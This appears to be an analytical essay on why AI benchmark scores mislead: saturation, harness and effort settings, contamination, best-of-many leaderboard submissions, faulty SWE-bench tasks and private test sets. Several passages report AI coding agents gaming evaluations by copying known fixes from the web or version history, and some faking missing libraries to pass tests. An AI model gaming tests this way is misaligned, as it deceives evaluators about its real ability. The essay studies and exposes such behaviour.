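Newer benchmarks have clearly saturated faster, but the comparison is rough. These benchmarks were chosen because people follow them, and a less popular one may take longer to saturate because nobody tries to do well on it. The models also had more computing power and better tools at the end of each period than at the start.

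The averages don't show how uneven progress can be. ARC-AGI-1 took more than six years to saturate, but most of the gain came at the end, after language models had long scored close to zero. A funder projecting the early trend would have expected the test to last for decades. A slow start is poor evidence that a benchmark will last, and an unwise basis for a multi-year target.

Once models solve nearly every problem on a test, it can no longer measure how much better newer models are. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon in November on an index that combines several benchmarks. On Tier 4, though, neither model could beat GPT-6 Astra by more than one problem, however much better it was.

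### When saturation means that a task is mastered

Akhtar and Reuel stress that if a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, saturation may simply mean that models have mastered the task. If so, the developer has achieved the goal the indicator was meant to track, and replacing the test with a harder one would only change that goal.

An evaluator needs more than the score to justify that conclusion. Models should score about the same on new items written to the same specification, since a model that had memorised the old items would do worse. This check matters for MATH-500, where five models score between 98.2% and 99.2% and contamination is a known problem. The evaluator also needs to read the remaining mistakes. If most come from faulty items, the models have reached the real ceiling. If most are on geometry problems, the models have mastered the rest of the test but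 not geometry, even though the overall score is the same.

The test must also be large enough to support the claim. A model that correctly answered 40 of the 43 sound virology questions in MMLU scored 93%, but its true score on such questions could be between about 81% and 98%. Even a model that solved all 41 problems in Tier 4 might fail 7% of similar problems.

As with safety indicators, the acceptable failure rate depends on the use. Getting 98% of drug-dose calculations right is enough to pass an exam, but a hospital that runs 10,000 of them a week at that accuracy would get 200 wrong doses. A mathematician looking for ideas may find a model that is right 90% of the time as useful as one that is right 98% of the time, if answers are quick to check.

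## How scores rise without the capability

The same model can get scores that differ by far more than chance would explain. In September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%, and the gap came from the test conditions. Scores can also rise because answers leaked to the model, because its developer trained it for one test's format, or because someone reported the best of many attempts.

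### Harness, effort and budget

The unfamiliar environments in ARC-AGI-3 are small games. The score depends on which levels the model completes and how many actions it takes compared with people. A game can last for hundreds of actions, so a model that forgets what it has learned will do badly.

Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before its next move. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest entries. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the 99.9% score, keeps the reasoning between moves and condenses a long history into a summary.

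The two headline scores also used different levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts. Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness at maximum effort and 99.9% under the adapter at a lower setting called high. When both runs used high effort, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%, so changing the harness added about 45 points. Across effort settings, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% under the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% under the adapter. Longer thinking probably helped most when the model had to rebuild its understanding at every step.

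A $30,000 spending limit would also have stopped every run under the Standard harness except the one at maximum effort, which cost about $26,000. Each of the others cost more than $37,000.

ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses. It uses the Standard one to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to see what a model can do with features its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends its own settings even for comparisons, because its products use them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this, since those settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, but it is right that an identical harness can handicap one model more than another, in this case a model trained to keep its reasoning. However, if every developer supplies its own harness, a gap between two models' scores partly reflects the quality of the harnesses.

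Comparing scores from different harnesses is harder to defend. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the 99.9%. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including its own, compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but about 37 of the reported 92 points came from the change of harness.

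Harness effects are often much smaller. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 software tasks under three harnesses. GLM-5.3's scores varied by 0.9 points across harnesses and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but a weaker model, Inkling, varied by 7.5. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another, so its scores might have varied more under a tight token budget. An evaluator therefore can't measure the harness effect on one model and subtract it from the other models' scores.

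Astra would have both met and missed a target of "80% on ARC-AGI-3" on the same day. To prevent this, an indicator should specify the harness and its version, the effort setting, the limits on tokens, time and money, the tools and network access, and the number of attempts. If one of these has to change, the evaluator can run an older model under both sets of conditions to measure how much the change affects the score.

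### How answers reach a model

In one SWE-bench task, the web framework Django makes a needless database query when somebody logs in without a username. The fix that Django's programmers wrote is public, and it can reach a model in four ways:

- The developer trains the model on a copy of the benchmark that includes the task and its fix.
- The training data includes a blog post that explains the fix in different words.
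- The developer trains the model on Django's source code and release notes, without using any benchmark file.
- The model finds the fix on the web during the test.

Removing copies of a benchmark from the training data can still leave reworded questions and the source material the benchmark was drawn from. A simple filter misses reworded questions. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues trained a small model on reworded test questions, and it matched GPT-4's scores on those benchmarks. Shared source material is even harder to avoid, because developers have good reasons to train a coding model on Django's code.

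Looking up answers has become a bigger source of inflated scores as models have gained web access. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web and read pages before answering. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch found a page with both the question and its answer for 507 of 2,089 questions, or 24%. Its accuracy was about 97.5% on most of these, compared with 84.4% on questions where its searches turned up only links to likely benchmark sources.

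If leaked answers raised accuracy by 13 points on a quarter of the questions, they added about 3 points to the total. Web search as a whole raised the agent's score from 72.5% to 87.3%, so most of that gain would come from ordinary research. The estimate assumes that the groups of questions are equally hard, which is doubtful because the agent scored only 61.7% on questions whose text it found online without the answer.

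Software agents have copied answers far more often. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports a study by Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own models. An AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and concluded that the agent had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful ones. It usually found the fix on the web and sometimes in the project's version history, included with the task. When Cursor blocked access to both sources, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

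The 63% figure overstates the inflation. It corresponds to about 55% of all the tasks, but the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have solved around three quarters of the copied tasks without help. Dan and colleagues found a similar proportion. A frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them (68%) after they blocked GitHub. Measuring how much copying changed a score requires a rerun with the sources blocked, because an audit of transcripts shows only how common copying is.

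The rerun is also imperfect, because it blocks legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation. Some results also change for other reasons. Dan and colleagues describe a separate revision of the benchmark in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures, while 15 failures became passes.

Copying can distort a trend more than it distorts a single score. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test, Claude Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in Cursor's ordinary harness but by 6.0 points in the sealed one. More than half of the apparent progress disappeared because the newer model used outside sources much more. Jain adds that GPT models generally showed smaller gaps between the two harnesses, and that telling an agent not to stop working led to more attempts to cheat.

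### Training for a test's format

A developer can raise a score without any leaked items by training on material that resembles the test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on different mixtures of other instructions and conversations from Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena. They measured how often each version's answers won on ArenaHard, a set of prompts that resembles the site's. The win rate was 23.5% with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. The Arena data brought little benefit on other tasks.

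LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show what human voters would prefer. This is a fair limit on the claim about the leaderboard, but the experiment still shows that training on a test's style can double a model's score on it.

New questions in the same style would not expose training aimed at a benchmark's format, so the evaluator needs to test the same ability in another format. If a model improves at multiple-choice chemistry questions but not at planning experiments, the developer has probably trained it for the multiple-choice format.

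### Reporting the best of many submissions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some developers could privately test several unreleased variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish a score only for the one they chose. Singh and colleagues examined two million comparisons of 243 models from 42 providers, made between January 2024 and April 2025. Between January and March 2025, they counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. Meta's total rises to 43 when the site's leaderboard for images is included.

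Choosing the variant with the highest score tends to inflate the rating by chance, just as choosing the best of several benchmark runs does. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. On average, the highest rating among *k* equally good variants exceeds their true rating by about 0.56 standard errors for *k* = 2, 1.5 for *k* = 10 and 2.0 for *k* = 27. At that standard error, a developer with 27 identical variants could expect to gain about 22 points by publishing the highest score.

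LMArena replies that the two copies' intervals overlap, so nothing suggests they differ in quality. That is true, but it supports the paper's point, because a developer would still gain 17 points by publishing only the higher rating.

The size of the effect is less clear. The paper's simulations are a weak guide, because they show a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena says these values depend on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The top score among 50 equally good variants would be about 2.25 standard errors too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many votes each variant receives before the developer chooses one.

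New votes remove the luck but not the selection for voters' taste. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. If part of that gap is real, a developer who picks the higher-scoring version keeps an advantage on Arena however many people vote. LMArena considers this a benefit because the site helps developers find their best models. But the higher rating is progress only if voters' preferences match the ability the rating is meant to track.

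The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says it published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer may submit private variants if there is capacity. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew this was possible. The site's data is also useful for training models to do well on Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

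Many of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They recommend publishing every score and limiting each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. LMArena planned a milder change. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. Willison criticised LMArena's first reply for avoiding the main issue, that developers could choose among many private scores.

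### How to detect contamination

Of the six methods for detecting contamination, one requires access to the training data, one requires the model's probabilities, and four can work from the model's answers alone.

**Text overlap** is the oldest method. The developer searches the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. OpenAI did this for GPT-3 in 2020, with matches of up to 13 words. Outsiders usually can't repeat the search because developers rarely release their training data. The method also wrongly flags a test passage copied from Wikipedia when the training data contained the passage but not the question and answer, and it misses paraphrases and translations.

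**Marker strings**, or canary strings, are long random codes that a benchmark's owner places in every file containing test items, so that developers can delete any document containing the code before training. An outsider can also ask a model to complete the code, and a correct completion shows that some marked document was in the training data. But people often copy a question without the marker, and a model can learn the answers without memorising the code. A failed completion therefore doesn't show that the test items were absent from the training data.

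**Order tests** use the fact that the order of items in a benchmark file is often arbitrary. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability a model assigns to the published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled versions. If the model was not trained on the file, the published order should be no more likely than any shuffled version to rank highest, so the chance that it ranks above all of 99 random shuffles is 1 in 100.

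This test lets outsiders prove statistically, without the training data, that a model was trained on a benchmark. However, they need the model's token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. The test also works only if the model saw many benchmark items together in the published order, so it can't detect training on paraphrases or a shuffled copy.

**Freshly written equivalents** show how much a score depends on familiar questions. For GSM1k (2024), Scale AI researchers commissioned more than a thousand new school mathematics problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. The largest drop from GSM8K to the new problems was 13 points in the paper's first version and 8 points in the revised one. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop, so their GSM8K scores had not been very misleading.

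The method requires writers who can reproduce the original difficulty, because lower scores on slightly harder new problems would look like evidence of contamination. It also needs many items. With 1,200 problems in each set and scores around 80%, chance alone can produce a gap of about 3 points. The new problems remain useful only while developers can't see them.

**Altered items** take less work to write than new ones. The evaluator changes the names and numbers in an old problem and checks whether the model still solves it. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) did this with templates based on GSM8K and found that scores varied between versions of the same problem and usually fell when the numbers changed. A drop can mean that the model had memorised the original or that the new numbers make the arithmetic harder. A model that memorised the solution method may pass every version.

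**Comparison across a training cut-off** compares a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collected programming problems with their publication dates and found that some DeepSeek models did much worse on problems published after the models' release. The method needs accurate dates and a model that can't search the web. Later problems may also simply be harder, which a second model with a later cut-off can help to check. If each model's scores fall at its own cut-off, the likely cause is exposure to the earlier problems in training, whereas a fall at the same date for both models suggests that the problems got harder.

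These results from 2020 to 2024 mostly concern models that answered without long reasoning, and their estimates don't describe current models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested models that researchers were using to study reasoning training. When given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, a Qwen2.5 mathematics model reproduced the rest exactly more than half the time. It could not do this for problems published after its release. This explained why rewarding the model at random had improved its MATH-500 score. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

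*On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that developers can easily hide contamination, even unintentionally. Several detection methods could identify a model trained on test items, but a short period of reinforcement learning, the usual next stage for a reasoning model, removed most of the signal. When the researchers trained a finished reasoning model on test questions with worked solutions, most methods did little better than guessing. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model is uncontaminated, and testing it on new items is a safer check.

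### The SWE-bench audits

OpenAI's handling of SWE-bench shows how faulty tests and contamination can combine. Each task comes from a bug in open-source software that programmers have already fixed. The model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had each of 1,699 tasks reviewed by three software engineers and selected 500 for SWE-bench Verified.

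By February 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the top score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. The engineers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), which is 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4% figure is not an error rate for the whole benchmark.

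The most common problem, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required details of the original solution. In one task, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one task described a single mathematical fault, but its tests covered three.

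OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 supplied it from memory, recalling in its reasoning that Django had added the parameter around version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the gain of the previous six months.

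OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorised solutions by having GPT-5 question them for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the answers and could change its approach after each reply, while another model judged how much the replies revealed. All three models reproduced details that they must have seen in training. Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini, given only the task's ID, reproduced the fix and its line numbers.

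The evidence is uneven. GPT-5.2 recalled the Django login fix after seeing a description of the fault, but many programmers would write the same two lines from that description. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given some away, although OpenAI used another judge to check the strongest cases for this. Most importantly, the examples prove exposure but don't show how many points it added. OpenAI also left reasoning models out of the questioning, so the test did not cover the kind of model that usually gets the top scores.

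Independent work supports this. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam asked models to name the faulty file from the issue description, without seeing the code. The best result was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside SWE-bench. Famous projects may have more predictable file names, which could explain some of the gap, but such a large difference suggests memorization as well.

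OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and seemed less contaminated. Within eight months, the top score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. The agent review, which ended with a researcher's judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%).

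If the engineers were right that 482 tasks were sound, the top model, which scored 80.3% (587 passes), must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. In about 69 tasks, the engineers considered the main fault to be weak tests, which let an incomplete solution pass. Even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks with other faults. It may have guessed the missing requirements or learned them from the known fix.

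A broken task can therefore push the score either way, so the share of broken tasks doesn't show whether a score is too high or too low. Dan and colleagues, some of whom also created SWE-Bench Pro, later repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. They sorted the faults as follows, with each task counted once:

| Fault | Usual effect on the score | Tasks repaired or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | Lowers it | 141 |
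| Instructions contradict the tests | Lowers it | 15 |
| The grading software or test environment is faulty | Lowers it | 247 |
| Instructions reveal part of the solution or tests | Raises it | 22 |
| Tests leave part of the task unchecked | Raises it | 34 |
| Other | Unclear | 21 |

Faults that lower scores outnumber the others by about seven to one, although many of the grading repairs may not have changed any model's result. A fault that lowers most scores can still put a contaminated model ahead. A model that solves a task honestly can fail because of an unstated requirement, which a contaminated model can meet because it has memorized the original fix.

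Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired benchmark. Dan and colleagues blocked the web and graded each solution in a fresh copy of the environment, because some agents had faked missing software libraries to pass. They can't rule out memorisation, since the projects and fixes are older than the models. The score is good evidence that the model can produce these fixes without looking them up, but weaker evidence that it could fix unfamiliar software equally well.

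The case against the original SWE-Bench Pro doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI. OpenAI sells coding models, benefits if the industry abandons a test on which its rivals do well, and chose which tasks and models to examine. But it published evidence against its own model, and other groups found similar problems. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit that judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had dropped the benchmark before OpenAI did because some models were copying solutions.

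### How to tell the causes apart

An unusual pattern of scores is often the first sign of a problem. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model in training that gained about 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend without a similar gain on other benchmarks. The developer then found that the model was taking solutions from the version history. The table lists common patterns and a check for each.

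| Pattern | Likely cause | Check that would distinguish it from real progress |
|---|---|---|
| One score jumps but related tests stay flat | The model finds answers or exploits the grading | Read the transcripts, then rerun with the web and version history closed. A real gain mostly survives. |
| A new model's score rises along with a new harness or effort setting | Different test conditions | Run the old and new models under both sets of conditions. Real progress appears within each set. |
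| A model does worse on new items than on old ones | Memorised items, or harder new items | Give both sets to people, or to a model that predates the benchmark. If they also do worse, the new items are harder. |
| Scores fall for items published after a certain date | Exposure in training, or a change in difficulty | Test a model with a later cut-off. If exposure is the cause, its fall comes later. |
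| A model meets requirements that the task never states | It remembers the original solution | State the requirement and retest several models. If the others catch up, the lead came from memory or guessing. |
| A model does well on new items in the same format but poorly in other formats | Training aimed at the format | Test the same ability in a format the developer did not expect. Real progress carries over. |
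| The published score is the best of many variants or runs | Lucky selection | Collect new votes or runs for the chosen model only. A lucky lead shrinks. |
| Every model's score rises after a revision of the benchmark | Repaired faults, or easier instructions | Run the same models on both versions and read the items whose results changed. |

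## Keeping a benchmark informative with new, private and harder tasks

When a benchmark's answers have leaked or its top scores are all close to the maximum, its owner has to change the tasks. Hiding tasks, using recent ones and generating variants mainly guard against contamination, while writing tasks that current models fail mainly delays saturation. Problems that nobody has solved offer some protection against both.

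### Held-out and dated questions

Developers never see a held-out test set, which is run by its owner or a trusted partner. The software company Zapier owns AutomationBench, which tests office work across simulated apps such as Gmail and Salesforce. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs the benchmark's 657 unpublished tasks in collaboration with Zapier. CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, keeps only its answers private. This is weaker protection, because anyone who can read the questions could pay physicists to solve them and train a model on the solutions.

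The owner of a private benchmark has to pay for every run or maintain a grading server. The questions can also leak, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but outsiders can't check whether the developer complies.

A dated test, such as LiveCodeBench or LiveBench, uses questions that appeared after the model's training data ends. It needs a steady supply of new questions, because later models may have trained on the old ones. If a test has 600 questions spread evenly over the past year, and a model's training data ends four months ago, only 200 are safe to use for that model. The standard error is then about 1.7 times as large as it would be with all 600. A comparison of two models can use only the questions that are newer than both models' training data.

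Recent questions are also no harder than old ones. The AIME mathematics competition sets new problems of roughly the same difficulty every year, and *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% on the 2025 edition. Those problems were about ten months old when OpenAI released GPT-5.2, so leakage may have helped, but a new edition of the same difficulty would still have left little room for higher scores.

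### Generated variants and items aimed at current models

A program can write test items too. τ²-Bench Telecom uses 114 customer-service tasks, such as restoring a simulated customer's mobile data, selected from 2,285 that a program generated. Most of the work is in writing the generator, after which another thousand tasks take almost no effort. New variants prevent a model from scoring well by memorising particular answers, but not by learning how the generator builds its tasks. Adding more of them narrows the error bar without widening what the test covers.

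Dynabench, a platform Facebook researchers launched in 2020, was an early attempt to keep a test hard. A person wrote a question, saw the model's answer at once, and kept trying until the model got one wrong. Other people then checked that a human could answer that question. Researchers could train a new model on the collected questions and start another round against it.

This method addresses saturation directly because it selects new items that the targeted model fails. As models improve, writers need more attempts to find each failure. The selection also biases comparisons against the targeted model, since a rival with different weaknesses will score higher on the same items without being better overall.

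Selecting questions that a model fails also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 5 of 100 draft questions have a wrong answer key, and the model is marked wrong on all 5 but solves 80% of the other 95. Keeping only the questions it failed leaves 19 sound ones and 5 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. A test built this way needs a more careful audit than an ordinary one.

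An owner can also apply the idea to existing items by deleting the easy ones. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis cut CritPt from 70 problems to 40 by removing the 30 that seven frontier models had solved in all five attempts. If one model solves 56 of the 70 and another solves 63, including those 30, their scores change from 80% and 90% to 65% and 82.5%. The gap grows from 10 points to 17.5, but the evidence that one model is better is unchanged, because their results still differ on the same problems. Artificial Analysis still runs all 70 problems and reports the score on the remaining 40, so the cut doesn't make the test cheaper either.

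### Problems that nobody has solved

Benchmarks can use open research problems, which have no answers to leak. AI systems had already solved some of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but Epoch AI found such results hard to interpret because it was unclear how significant the problems were or how hard people had tried to solve them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents Epoch AI's new benchmark as a more rigorous use of these problems.

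Bloom chose the 68 problems from 652 open ones for their mathematical interest and difficulty. Every system gets one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt, so a full run costs at most $20,400. Lean checks the proofs, so no human marker is needed. But it checks them only against the formal statement, so if the translation of a conjecture into Lean has a gap, a model could prove something easier than the real problem.

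GPT-6 Astra's 3% represents two solved problems. Solving them is a striking mathematical result, but the score is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 10%. It would not reliably place Astra ahead of a rival that solved none, because two equally capable models that differed on two problems would have both differences favor the same model half the time. The highest achievable score is also unknown, since some of the conjectures may stay out of reach for decades.

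Problems also stop being a fair test once a model could have read their solutions in training. By the end of October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI. No model it had tested by then had a published training cut-off later than June 2026, which is before any of the solutions, but a model trained in 2027 could have read all 17. Dropping those problems would leave 51 that no earlier model had solved, so every earlier model would score zero. If the new model solved three of the 51, the rise from zero would exaggerate its progress, because the problems that earlier models had solved would no longer count.

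### The Artificial Analysis index in 2026

Artificial Analysis used several of these methods in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of scores on about ten benchmarks. The index went through nine versions between January and November 2026, and the table shows the five that added or removed tests. For v4.1 and v5.0, the private share is the sum of the published weights of the private tests. For v4.0, it counts only AA-Omniscience, using the weight reported by VentureBeat.

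| Version | Month | Removed | Added or upgraded | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | At least 12.5% |
| 4.1 | June | IFBench, τ²-Bench Telecom | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1, GDPval-AA v2 | 18% |
| 4.2 | September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | 40% |
| 4.3 | September | τ³-Banking | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 45% |
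| 5.0 | October | Humanity's Last Exam, SciCode, AA-LCR, GDPval-AA | HLE-Diamond, FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science | 60% |

VentureBeat reports that the January revision, which it attributes to saturation, lowered the top score from 73 to 50. Two of the three tests removed, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, used questions with known release dates. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it no longer distinguished frontier models well enough. The company removed GPQA Diamond in September for the same reason. It did not explain the October removals in its version history, but HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up version of the test it replaced.

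The new tests are mostly longer and closer to real work. AA-Briefcase gives a model tasks from business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files. FrontierCode 2.0 tests models on changes to open-source software, graded on whether the software's maintainers would accept them. Even these tests can be dropped from the index quickly. GDPval-AA, which uses office tasks from 44 occupations, was added in January, had the largest weight in June at 20%, and had been removed by November.

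Artificial Analysis said it was increasing the private share to stop developers from gaming the index. About a third of the September increase from 18% to 40% came from giving more weight to private tests already in the index, and the rest came from AA-Briefcase.

### Why open-weight models fell behind on v5

The October revision widened the gap between the overall leader and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that the best open-weight model trailed by 3 points on v4.3 and by 12 on v5, where Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. Kimi's developer had not yet released that model's weights, and the best models with released weights scored 32. IT之家 concludes that v5 removed points that some developers had gained by optimising for public questions.

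That explanation fits the result, but so does a simpler one. The new tasks are harder and require more independent work, and open models could be worse at such work even if they never trained on a test.

Earlier revisions offer a partial check because version 4.1 made the tasks harder while more than 80% of the index stayed public, whereas the September revisions also raised the private share to 45%. The April scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and the August score for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 comes from Willison. The other scores come from Artificial Analysis' announcements, including its July comparison and its post on v4.3.

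| Revision | Model | Weights | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 4.1 | GPT-5.5 | Closed | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Kimi K2.6 | Open | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Open | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 52 | 44 | −8 |
| 4.1 to 4.3 | Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 60 | 50 | −10 |
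| 4.1 to 4.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| 4.1 to 4.3 | GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | 55 | 42 | −13 |
| 4.1 to 4.3 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | 51 | 38 | −13 |
| 4.1 to 4.3 | Kimi K3 | Open | 57 | 44 | −13 |
| 4.1 to 4.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Open | 53 | 36 | −17 |
| 4.1 to 4.3 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Open | 42 | 26 | −16 |

On the mostly public v4.1, open models already lost more than GPT-5.5, but so did Google's closed Gemini. In September, Kimi K3 lost as much as OpenAI's two smaller models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 lost 4 points more than Luna, which had started from a similar score. Training on public tests could explain a difference of a few points for some open models, but it is unlikely to explain most of the falls, because closed models had large ones too.

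The individual test results in v5 also count against IT之家's reading. The two gaps it calls most glaring are both on public tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, compared with 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. On the private FrontierCode 2.0, the open DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%.

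Terminal-Bench-Science is weak evidence here because it came out after the models were trained, so they could no more have trained on it than on a private test. HLE-Diamond is better evidence because it derives from questions that had been public since January 2025. If open models owed their earlier scores mainly to training on public questions, they should have kept up on this test.

Harder tasks can also widen the gap between two models' scores by themselves. On the logistic curve described earlier, models with log-odds of success of 3 and 2 score 95% and 88%. If harder tasks lower both log-odds by 2.5, the models score 62% and 38%. The gap grows from 7 points to 24, even though neither model has changed and nobody has cheated. This matters most when the old test was nearly saturated, as GPQA Diamond was.

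To separate the two explanations, an evaluator could write private twins of the old public tasks, matched in style and difficulty, and give both sets and the new tasks to open and closed models. Suppose the scores were:

| | Old public tasks | Private twins | New private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | 70% | 66% | 40% |
| Closed model | 72% | 71% | 55% |

The open model falls 30 points in all and the closed one 17, a difference of 13. Only 3 of those points appear when the tasks become private, and the other 10 appear when they become harder. The evaluator would also need to check that the private twins were no harder than the originals.

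Artificial Analysis may already have the data for a smaller version of this test. The original AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, had 6,000 questions, and the company had published 600 of them. If those 600 were typical of the rest, a model trained after their publication should score about the same on the public and private questions unless it had learned from the public ones. For a model that gets about half the questions right, a gap of more than 4 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. Comparing that gap between open and closed models would show whether open models depend more on public questions, at least for factual knowledge.

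### What secrecy prevents and what it costs

A private test can still saturate. Akhtar and Reuel found no sign that secrecy prevents saturation, though only four of their benchmarks were private. CritPt is a clearer example. The best model scored 11.5% in January 2026, and by October seven models could solve 30 of the 70 problems (43%) in its second version every time. Version 5 of the index was 60% private, yet its top score rose from 58 at launch to the 65 that PYMNTS reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

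Keeping tests private is still worthwhile, even if they saturate as quickly as public ones. Secrecy limits leaked answers and training aimed at known items, so a rise in a private score is less likely to be misleading. It can't stop scores from rising as models get better at physics, and a test whose scores didn't rise with ability would be useless as an indicator.

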